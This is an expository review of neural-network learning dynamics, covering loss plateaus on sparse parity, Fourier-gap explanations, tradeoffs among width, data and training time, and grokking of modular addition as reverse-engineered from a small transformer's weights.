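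In almost every architecture, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose abruptly to 100%. This plateau comes before the network has fitted anything, whereas in grokking the training loss is already low during the plateau. The networks could also find the hidden bits when Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49% of the labels at random. Gaussian elimination can't cope with wrong labels, so the networks were not using a disguised form of it.

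### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues found several results that are hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD finds the hidden set by luck. On that view, noise changes the weights at random until they happen to pick out the right set, which could explain the long plateau followed by sudden success.

A random search has the same chance of success on every try, so some searches finish very early. With 19,600 candidate sets, about 50 in a million searches would find the right one on the first guess. In a million training runs, Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes. Some runs took much longer than the median, but none took far less.

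The length of the plateau also depended mainly on the starting weights. When Barak and colleagues repeated a run from the same starting weights with different random examples, the loss followed a similar curve and dropped at about the same time. If noise in the examples drove the search, these repeats should have differed widely.

On small problems, training time grew roughly as a power of the string length n, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden bits k. A blind search through the possible weights would take time exponential in n, even for small k. Nothing in the architecture or the starting weights favours functions of few bits, so the network must learn this property from the data. The scaling on small problems would also fit a random search restricted to sets of k bits, which would take about n^k tries. But that search would keep the same exponent for longer strings, and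 in the experiments the exponent increased.

If each hidden neuron searched independently, a network with ten times as many neurons would need about a tenth of the time. Barak and colleagues varied the width from one neuron to three million, with three hidden bits, and found no such speed-up. Beyond a certain width, the typical training time levelled off, and extra neurons mainly made very slow runs less common.

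### The hidden set in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues' explanation uses the Fourier components of Boolean functions. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Each term is a Fourier component. Its weight, the Fourier coefficient, is the average of the function times that parity over all inputs.

Now take a single ReLU neuron with all its weights at 1, and let the loss be minus the label times the neuron's output. The neuron is "on" when the sum of its inputs is positive, and only then does changing a weight affect the output. One update of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes weight i by

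η × average of (y · xᵢ · on)

where y is the label and "on" is 1 or 0. If bit i belongs to the hidden set, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves the parity of the other k − 1 hidden bits. If it doesn't, the result is the parity of k + 1 bits. Each weight's update is thus a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on-off function, for a parity of k − 1 bits if the weight is relevant and of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these coefficients the Fourier gap.

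With five bits, where bits 1 and 2 are hidden, the neuron is on for the 16 of 32 inputs that have more +1s than −1s.

| Weight | y · xᵢ | Times +1 while on | Times −1 while on | Average over all 32 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 (relevant) | x₂ | 11 | 5 | 6/32 = 3/16 |
| Bit 3 (irrelevant) | x₁x₂x₃ | 7 | 9 | −2/32 = −1/16 |

Bit 2 behaves like bit 1, and bits 4 and 5 behave like bit 3. The gradient is three times as large on the relevant bits as on the others, so its two largest entries already identify the hidden set. But a single ReLU neuron can't compute the parity, however long it trains.

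Repeated updates widen the difference. With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact averages, each update adds about 0.019 to the two relevant weights and subtracts about 0.006 from the other three. After 18 updates, the relevant weights are more than one and a half times as large as the others, so two relevant bits can outweigh the three irrelevant ones. This changes which inputs turn the neuron on. The gradient grows to 1/4 on the relevant bits and 1/8 on the irrelevant ones, so the weights separate faster. After 89 updates, the irrelevant weights have reached zero and the relevant ones have risen to 3.1.

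The neuron is now on only when both hidden bits are +1. A second neuron that starts with all its weights at −1 develops in mirror image and ends up on only when both are −1. The readout can then compute the parity by adding the two outputs, rescaling the sum and subtracting 1.

### From a faint signal to a trained network

The signal is much fainter in longer strings. For an even number of hidden bits and an odd n, the gradient from these starting weights is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large on relevant bits as on irrelevant ones. This ratio improves as n grows, but both values shrink. With 31 bits and four hidden ones, they are about 0.0025 and 0.0003. A single example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so it takes roughly 80,000 examples to bring the noise down to the size of the larger value. (If k is odd, both values are zero for this neuron, and it needs a bias to break the symmetry.)

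SGD with small batches can still pick up such a signal because the weights accumulate all past updates. If the gradient stayed as it was at the start, the signal in a relevant weight would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise would grow only as the square root of that number. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift explains why the scaling gets worse for long strings. The drift can also help, since they found that the Fourier gap grew during training in neurons with a sine-wave response, although their theory doesn't predict this.

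This account suggests a simple progress measure, which is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

Barak and colleagues plotted this measure alongside the loss. It rose steadily through the plateau, and it followed a clearly different path when they trained the network on random labels. Plots of individual weights showed the relevant weights separating from the irrelevant ones, and the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the others.

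Barak and colleagues point out that a progress measure alone proves little. A program that tried every set of k bits in alphabetical order would also make steady progress, measurable by counting its steps. Hidden progress does rule out a search with no memory of earlier attempts, but the evidence that the Fourier gap is the mechanism comes from the gradient.

### Why the drop is sudden

Barak and colleagues could prove that the error stays flat and then drops for a simplified product network. It divides the n bits into k equal blocks, each containing one hidden bit, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. With the same loss as before and exact averages, the irrelevant weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If they all start at 1, they share a single value v, which follows

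dv/dt = v^(k−1)

For k = 3, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). The weight takes half of the total time to grow from 1 to 2 but only a tenth to grow from 10 to infinity. The network's answers improve only once v is large enough to outweigh the noise from the other bits in the block. With 100 bits in each block, the error is still above 48% after two-thirds of the time and about 34% after nine-tenths, and it then falls to zero. By the general theorem for k ≥ 3 hidden bits, the share of time left once the error drops below 49% shrinks at least as fast as m^(1−k/2), where m is the number of bits in a block.

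The drop is therefore sudden even though the growth follows one smooth equation with no randomness. Barak and colleagues also proved that SGD succeeds on the same network with any batch size, even a single example, although their bound of about m^(2k−1) updates is well above what the experiments needed.

Some networks have no plateau. With large batches, the error fell steadily from the start in MLPs whose 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons raise their input to the power k instead of applying a ReLU. Barak and colleagues did not determine why.

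### What remains unproved for ordinary networks

For ReLU networks, Barak and colleagues' proof assumes that every first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1, that k is even, and that the first batch contains on the order of n^k examples. It also assumes that the first update uses enough weight decay to erase the starting weights, so the first layer then holds little more than the first gradient, and that only the readout is trained after that. The experiments also worked with a single example per update and with starting weights drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution, and the proof covers neither case. For 15-bit strings, Barak and colleagues calculated the Fourier gap of randomly drawn weights exactly and found it was often comparable to the gap for equal weights.

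Later work shows that the starting weights matter a great deal when the hidden set is large. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all n bits when each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1, but not when enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, use the same Fourier coefficients to explain the failure. For a neuron with Gaussian weights and no bias, the average squared coefficient for a parity of k bits is below 6e^(−k/4). For the parity of all 101 bits in a string, the typical coefficient is therefore below 0.00001, compared with 0.04 for a neuron with equal weights. They proved that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise then moves almost at random, unless it runs for a number of steps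 exponential in k. They used the same simple loss as in the five-bit example.

Their result doesn't conflict with the experiments, because the bound is uninformative for three or four hidden bits. But it does mean that no proof based on the Fourier gap can extend to Gaussian weights for hidden sets of every size. Neither result covers the case of a few hidden bits, small batches and ordinary starting weights. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales (2025)*, theorists conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) updates in this case, and have proved this under specific assumptions, including for some noisy forms of gradient descent.

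For two hidden bits, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model (2026)* brings theory closer to practice by analysing a ReLU network whose two layers train together, with fresh batches and small random starting weights.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, ask how wide a network has to be to discover a parity. Once the hidden set is known, about k neurons can compute it, whatever the length of the string. Finding the set takes more. In their idealised model of training, with non-negative starting weights, the requirement is roughly

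effective width × number of fresh examples ≈ n^(k−1)

Effective width counts how many distinct responses the neurons have, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. Singh and colleagues get a stronger signal from neurons that each sum only a small pool of bits, but the network then needs many such neurons to cover every possible hidden set. This may help explain why Barak and colleagues gained so little speed from millions of neurons. Each of their neurons took in the whole string, and adding more did not necessarily add many new kinds of response.

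### Plateaus beyond parity

A plateau could also mean that the network is stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss, until noise pushes it out. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness (2026)* shows that parity can be hard to learn even without such local minima. It studies tree-shaped networks that combine the bits in pairs. A downhill path leads out of a half-learned parity of all n bits, but the slope is extremely shallow because every such path has order at least n/2. For a path of order 15, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 0.1¹⁵.

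Experiments on a different small task also count against the idea that noise drives the escape from the plateau. In *Marginals Before Conditionals (2026)*, noisier training lengthened the plateau. Raising the noise through the learning rate made the escape 3.6 times slower, and raising it through the batch size made it 1.8 times slower, measured by the amount of data used.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. During a plateau, most neurons are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards a direction that correlates with the remaining error. Its weights also grow, and they grow faster as they get larger, until the neuron becomes active and the loss drops. This changes the remaining error, so the other dormant neurons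 start turning towards new directions, and the cycle repeats.

The theory also predicts how long a plateau lasts. If a dormant neuron of size s has a correlation with the remaining error proportional to s^κ, its waiting time depends on −log s when κ is 2, and on (s^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) when κ is larger. For a starting size of 0.01, these expressions give 4.6 for κ = 2, 99 for κ = 3 and about 5,000 for κ = 4. Kunin and colleagues proved that their description becomes exact for one very simple kind of network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but the general case is open. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit (2025)* also describes a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

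Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, go further in simplifying the network. They replace all of its neurons with one adjustable number for each relevant input and one for each term of the target function. For a target that is the product of two inputs, the loss becomes

½(1 − c·b·a₁·a₂)²

where c is a constant and b, a₁ and a₂ are the adjustable numbers. Each of them grows slowly while the others are small, much as the weights do in the product network. With Gaussian inputs, this equation roughly predicted the loss curves of real MLPs, including the separate drops for targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. Such a target gives the network an easy first step, which a parity on its own lacks. Turnbull and colleagues have no rigorous explanation for the good match, and the equation can't describe individual neurons specialising.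 Its predictions are worse for targets where specialisation matters.

Most of the evidence for hidden progress on parity comes from watching the weights. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, instead intervened during training to see what causes a plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer on fresh sequences of 16 numbers to copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Unlike parity, this task allows partial success, and the network learned to copy the first number early in the plateau.

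Gopalani and Hu measure progress by the share of attention that goes to the correct positions. This share rose noticeably between about updates 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. Multiplying the attention to those positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. They also gave new networks the attention and embedding weights from a finished run and trained only the later layers. These networks learned much faster and had no significant plateau. Starting with a trained MLP instead made little difference, so the slow part of training was learning where to attend.

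## Sparse parity with a fixed sample: data, width, time and chance

When every update uses new strings, longer training always means more data. With a fixed sample, researchers can vary the number of examples and the number of updates separately. Barak and colleagues did a few extra runs that varied only the sample size. The network grokked at two intermediate sample sizes and could learn from far fewer than n^k examples.

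Several members of the same team then studied the question systematically in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023). They treat data, network size, training time and luck as four resources, and ask how far more of one can make up for less of another.

### A minimum for the four resources combined

Suppose a network has r parameters, training makes T updates, and each entry of the gradient may be wrong by up to τ. To learn any parity of k bits out of n with a probability above δ, training needs

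r · T / τ² > δ · C(n, k) / 2

where C(n, k) is the number of possible hidden sets. Below this limit, there is at least one hidden set that training almost always misses. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the weights then develop exactly as they would if the labels contained no information about the set. The sample size enters through τ. Averaging over m examples leaves an error of about 1/√m, so 1/τ² is roughly the number of examples, apart from a logarithmic factor.

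The proof uses a counting argument. The hidden set affects each entry of the gradient through a Fourier coefficient, and the squares of all these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can change a given entry by more than the error τ. Over T updates with r entries each, at most rT/τ² sets can produce a change that large. If there are many more possible sets than that, the error can hide most of them.

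There are 64,684,950 ways to choose four hidden bits from a string of 200. For a 50% chance of success, rT/τ² must exceed about 16.2 million, where r is the number of parameters, T the number of updates and τ the gradient error. A network with 1,000 parameters and a gradient error of 0.1 therefore needs at least 162 updates. This minimum would fall to 17 with ten times as many parameters, ten times as many examples, or a target success probability of 5%.

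Real training needs far more than this bound requires. A network with ten hidden neurons and 200 inputs has 2,021 parameters, so 100,000 updates bring rT to about 200 million. That is well above the bound even if τ is 1, yet such networks often fail. The bound also doesn't show that gradient descent can trade one resource for another. Edelman and colleagues proved separately that it can do so for width and data.

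### Why width can replace data

The proof uses an unusual initialization in which each hidden neuron has s randomly chosen weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0, so it initially responds to only s of the n bits. If those s bits include the whole hidden set, the neuron has a larger Fourier gap between relevant and irrelevant weights, and it needs on the order of s^(k−1) examples to find the hidden bits instead of n^(k−1). If the neuron misses one hidden bit, its expected gradient is nonzero only on the weight for that bit, and if it misses two or more, its expected gradient is zero.

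The chance of such a lucky start is about (s/n)^k. With four hidden bits out of 200 and s = 51, one neuron in 259 is lucky, and it needs about 60 times fewer examples than a neuron connected to every bit. With s = 21, only one neuron in about 10,800 is lucky, but it needs about 860 times fewer examples. A wide network is likely to contain a few lucky neurons, and since all neurons train at once, the lucky ones can find the hidden bits for the whole network. Edelman and colleagues call these neurons "lottery tickets", a term from earlier work on small subnetworks that train well by themselves.

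For even k and s well above k, they proved that gradient descent then learns the parity with 99% probability. The theorem's sample size has an extra factor of about n², which they say a modified gradient would remove. They also analysed neurons that start with fewer than k non-zero weights, all on hidden bits, so that only the remaining hidden bits have to be learned. That proof covers a single update, after which part of the network approximately computes the parity, but it doesn't show that the full network goes on to learn it.

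A small experiment supports the idea of lucky neurons more directly. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, each starting with two non-zero weights, on fresh 50-bit strings with five hidden bits. They kept the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting weights and retrained them on new random examples. These five learned quickly, while most groups of five with new random starting weights did not, so the advantage was already present in the starting weights.

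### Two hundred thousand training runs

The main experiment covered about 200,000 runs of ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| String length | 50, 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 |
| Hidden bits | 3, 4 |
| Training examples | 100, 200, 300, 600, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, …, 600,000, 1,000,000, or fresh examples throughout |
| Hidden neurons | 10, 30, 100, 300, …, 30,000, 100,000 |
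| Starting weights | Small random values, or two non-zero weights per neuron |
| Runs per combination | 50 |

Every run used SGD with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. A run succeeded if its error on 10,000 held-out strings fell to 10% or less within 100,000 updates. Edelman and colleagues had tuned these settings for one case (three hidden bits out of 200, with 10,000 neurons), so other settings might shift the boundary between success and failure.

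Even the smallest sample identifies the hidden set in all of these tasks, so failures come from the training method, not from missing information.

Wider networks could learn from fewer examples. For a given sample size, the success rate rose with width or stayed the same, apart from small dips that chance can explain, such as one from 98% to 96%. At some sample sizes, increasing the width raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Classical theory predicts the opposite, because a wider network can memorise more. With a fixed sample, width does more than provide the limited speed-up seen with fresh examples, because a wider network is more likely to contain neurons that can learn from the few examples available.

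Starting each neuron with two non-zero weights also raised the success rate and reduced the number of examples and updates needed. The benefit was clearest for long strings, where networks with ordinary starting weights often failed. Two non-zero weights worked best in smaller trials, though Edelman and colleagues don't fully understand why.

Near the smallest workable sample size, the networks grokked, and they needed more updates when they had fewer examples. More examples didn't always help. As the sample grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed over a range of larger sizes, and succeeded again with very large samples. Wider networks did not have this range of failure, and sparse starting weights narrowed it but did not always remove it. Its position depended on the weight decay. Edelman and colleagues did not explain why it occurs.

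### When more examples slow training down

Later work offers a partial explanation for why extra data can hurt. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained networks on 20-bit strings with six hidden bits, using the whole training set for every update. Training took 1,500 updates with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible strings. Each update on the smaller set also took much less computation, so the total fell by a factor of about 100.

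They attribute the difference to accidental correlations, which are typically of size 1/√N in a sample of N examples and so are larger in small samples. These correlations make the readout weights grow faster, and larger readout weights increase the gradient in the first layer, where the network has to find the hidden bits. Training on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, although such labels contain no information about the hidden bits. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rate of each layer removed much of the difference, so a better-balanced network can gain much of the speed without using a smaller training set.

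Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a similar effect in transformers trained on parities of about half the bits in a string. Runs with thirty times as many examples, twice as many updates and a wider network had lower held-out accuracy. Their training accuracy was also low, so the transformers had not fitted their data when training stopped. When Paren increased the number of updates in proportion to the sample, the effect shrank but did not disappear. MLPs improved steadily with more data, but they also differed from the transformers in size, learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

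### From parity to tables of real data

Edelman and colleagues then tested whether width and sparse starting weights also help on real data. They chose 16 classification tasks, including credit decisions, electricity prices and particle physics, from a benchmark of tabular data. As in sparse parity, many of the inputs in such tables are irrelevant. They trained MLPs with one to three hidden layers on samples ranging from 0.1% of the training set to all of it, and repeated each setting 100 times.

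What worked for parity also improved the MLPs on these 16 tasks. Wider networks were almost always more accurate, and sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, especially with very small samples. Random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, still did better when data were scarce, winning on 14 of the 16 tasks with 1% of the data. With the full data, the best MLP had a lower median error on seven tasks, the best forest on eight, and they tied on one.

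### A small subnetwork takes over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined what changes inside a network when it groks sparse parity. They trained five networks on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, each labelled by the parity of the same three bits. Each network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 42,000 parameters, more than enough to memorise the sample.

To find which neurons the network needed, they removed neurons in order of incoming weight size, smallest first, and stopped just before any prediction changed. Early in training, the network needed a large part of its neurons. When held-out accuracy jumped, the number of necessary neurons fell abruptly, ending at six in three of the runs and eight in the other two.

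Merrill and colleagues traced these few neurons back through training. Their weights were about as large as those of other neurons until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly, while most other neurons shrank under weight decay. After the jump, the small group could reproduce the full network's answers alone, and the remaining neurons no longer could. They describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that computes the general rule. They think the growth of the sparse subnetwork causes the jump, but they didn't test this by intervening on the weights.

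The number of neurons is weak evidence about the algorithm, since networks with the same number can use different algorithms. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can each detect one, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six. Four neurons would be enough for a method based on counting, but none of the runs produced it.

"Memorising" is also too simple a description of the dense subnetwork. In a separate experiment, a transformer trained on modular addition had evidently learned that order doesn't matter before it grokked. Its held-out accuracy at that stage matched the share of questions it could answer by swapping the two numbers in a training example. On modular division, where swapping changes the answer, held-out accuracy stayed near zero.

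### Mapping success over sample size and noise

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, also found that trained networks rely mostly on a few neurons. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 35-bit strings, each correctly labeled with the parity of four hidden bits, using gradient descent with weight decay and random noise added to the weight updates. In one trained network, only nine neurons correlated strongly with the parity.

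A phase diagram of held-out error across many combinations of sample size and noise level κ shows a sharp boundary between failure and success. More examples or less noise usually helped a network succeed. However, the boundary bends around κ = 0.05, where moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed.

Göring and colleagues explain the boundary in two steps. First, with enough data, the learning signal overcomes weight decay and noise, and some neurons begin to align with the parity. These neurons then get larger updates and align further. As they reduce the remaining error, the other neurons get a weaker signal and weight decay keeps them small. This mechanism could explain the competition that Merrill and colleagues observed.

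A simple theory in which each neuron responds only to the average of the others predicted roughly where learning begins, but greatly underestimated how much the network improves afterward. Göring and colleagues added an adjustable weight scale for each input bit, so that relevant bits could have larger weights. The revised theory closely matched the boundary, including the bend. It describes networks after very long training, so it can't predict how many updates they need.

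Encouraging this kind of specialisation may help a network generalise. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain to an MLP and tested them on sparse parity and noisy XOR. Regulating the activity of individual neurons helped most, followed by making the connections sparser.

### Evening out the gradient

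The optimiser also affects how long a network takes to generalise. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) argues that grokking can occur because some directions in the weights learn much faster than others. It illustrates this with a linear classifier that has two inputs, one of which has a very small variance, ε. The classifier quickly fits the training data using the other input. If its starting weight on the low-variance input is large, correcting that weight takes on the order of 1/ε updates, and held-out accuracy stays poor until then.

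Their remedy uses the fact that the gradient of a layer is a matrix, which one can write as a sum of separate directions:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each s, called a singular value, is the strength of one direction. Egalitarian Gradient Descent (EGD) sets all the non-zero strengths to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. The optimiser Muon does something similar with a running average of gradients. On sparse parity, EGD reached 95% held-out accuracy much sooner than plain SGD:

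| Task | SGD, passes through the data | EGD, passes through the data | SGD, seconds | EGD, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400 bits | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| 3 of 100 bits | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
| 4 of 50 bits | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

The gain in time is smaller because finding the directions makes each update slower. Approximations that needed less computation were sometimes faster still, but two of them, including one that only rescaled each column of the gradient, never reached 95% with four hidden bits. The mathematical argument covers the linear classifier, so the evidence that EGD speeds up parity learning is experimental.

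### What a single run can show

A network that fails to learn a rule in one run at one sample size may still be able to learn it. A configuration that succeeds 30% of the time will fail in all of five runs 17% of the time. Even 50 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Trying a larger sample may not show whether the network can learn the rule either, since some of Edelman and colleagues' networks failed with more data after succeeding with less.

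Results from one task may also not carry over to another. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times as fast. The data needed also depends on the size of the problem. In modular addition, the necessary share of the table falls as the modulus grows, according to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025).

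Whether a network groks can depend on the seed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 190 runs on division modulo 199, with ten seeds for each of 19 network widths. Held-out accuracy rose without a delay in 157 runs and after a delay in 30, and the other three were unresolved. At every width, at least one seed produced no delay, so a researcher with only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion about that width.

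## Modular addition: reading a learned algorithm from the weights

To learn a sparse parity, a network mainly has to identify which inputs matter. In modular addition both numbers always matter, so the harder question is how the network combines them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied the weights of a small transformer and found that it added the numbers by rotation, although its training data contained no angles.

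### Addition as rotation

If p is 7, addition modulo p turns 5 + 4 into 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers 0 to 6 behave like seven evenly spaced marks on a circle, where counting on from 6 leads back to 0. The marks are 51.4° apart, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of the mark for 2.

A network doesn't have to subtract the full turn if it stores each position as a cosine and a sine, since both repeat after every turn. For a number a these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1 consecutive numbers are one mark apart, and at k = 2 they are two marks apart, so counting from 0 to 7 goes round the circle twice. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

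cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 5 and 4 at k = 1, they give −0.22 and 0.97, which are the coordinates of the mark for 2. The last step scores every possible answer c by its closeness to that position:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For each answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the readout can store them as weights. Multiplying the waves of a by the waves of b requires a non-linear part of the network.

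These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 at each of the three possible frequencies:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum of k = 1 and 2 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
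| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. Adding k = 2 widens the gap to 1.60, and adding k = 3 widens it to 3.50. The gap grows faster than the number of frequencies because different wrong answers score highest at each frequency: 1 and 3 at k = 1, 5 and 6 at k = 2, and 0 and 4 at k = 3.

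This lead determines the loss, and with a larger modulus a single frequency gives only a very small lead. Modulo 113, one frequency ranks the right answer first by only 0.0015, so the network would need very large weights to give that answer a high probability. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands 112 marks away, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the scores from the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network were added with equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong one about 2.6.

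### Evidence from one transformer

The network was a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, with 128 numbers representing each token, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 updates, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every update used all the training pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs came close to 100% only after about 10,000 updates. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) repeats this set-up and reports that the full run took 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor.

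The first clue was that the weights were periodic. A Fourier transform splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, and modulo 113 there are 56 frequencies. Only six were significantly large in the table that turns each input number into a list of values. The later layers relied on five of these (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The attention patterns, neurons and final scores were also periodic.

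The attention heads do part of the multiplication. Each head divides its attention between the two numbers, and the share it gives to a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Two of the heads pass on information that is also a wave of that frequency, so weighting it by attention multiplies the two waves, as the identities require. The other two heads mainly amplify all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this amplification makes up for weight decay, which keeps the initial representations small.

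Most MLP neurons specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The 44 neurons assigned to k = 14 influenced the final scores almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

The weights from the neurons to the 113 scores could be approximated using only 10 of a possible 113 independent directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. The error was below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Along each of these directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined output. A weighted sum of five waves of a + b − c explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

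Nanda and colleagues then changed the network to test whether it needed these parts:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only waves of a + b at the key frequencies in each neuron | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' combined output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

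The improvements in the table have no practical effect, because a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means a probability of 99.99998% for the right answer. Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing, since the loss in the last row is higher than the 4.73 that results from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Removing any one key frequency from the final scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

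Networks trained from four other seeds learned the same method, each with three or four key frequencies, which differed between seeds. Networks trained with other moduli, larger shares of the table or a second layer also learned it, as long as training included weight decay and the network generalised. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, fitted the description less well. Their number representations were not limited to a few frequencies, and at the lowest dropout rate the waves explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the scores. Later work has found other algorithms that start from the same waves, so periodic weights alone don't show how a network combines the waves.

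The absence of a clear pattern can mislead too. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, whose weights seem to contain nearly every frequency. Only a few frequencies stand out if one orders the numbers as successive powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network had turned multiplication into this kind of addition, but an ordinary Fourier transform hid it because the transform takes the numbers in their usual order.

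### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only a constant and the waves of a + b at the key frequencies in the final scores. It should be low once the rotation method works. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. If the network answers these pairs from memory, the deletion should hardly matter, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

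During the first 1,400 updates, training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted and held-out loss stayed high. The network was memorising and did not use the frequencies it later relied on.

Between updates 1,400 and 9,400, training and held-out loss barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depended on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation.

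Held-out loss dropped suddenly only in the clean-up phase, from update 9,400 to about 14,000. In this phase, the total size of the weights fell sharply, and the weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies. This happened because the rotation circuit already solved the task with smaller weights than memorisation needed, so weight decay could remove the memorised answers without raising the training loss much. Memorisation ended at around update 1,400 in all five seeds, but the timing of the later phases varied.

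The measures are limited in practice because computing them requires knowing the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and take the largest. But they had no way to predict when the drop would come.

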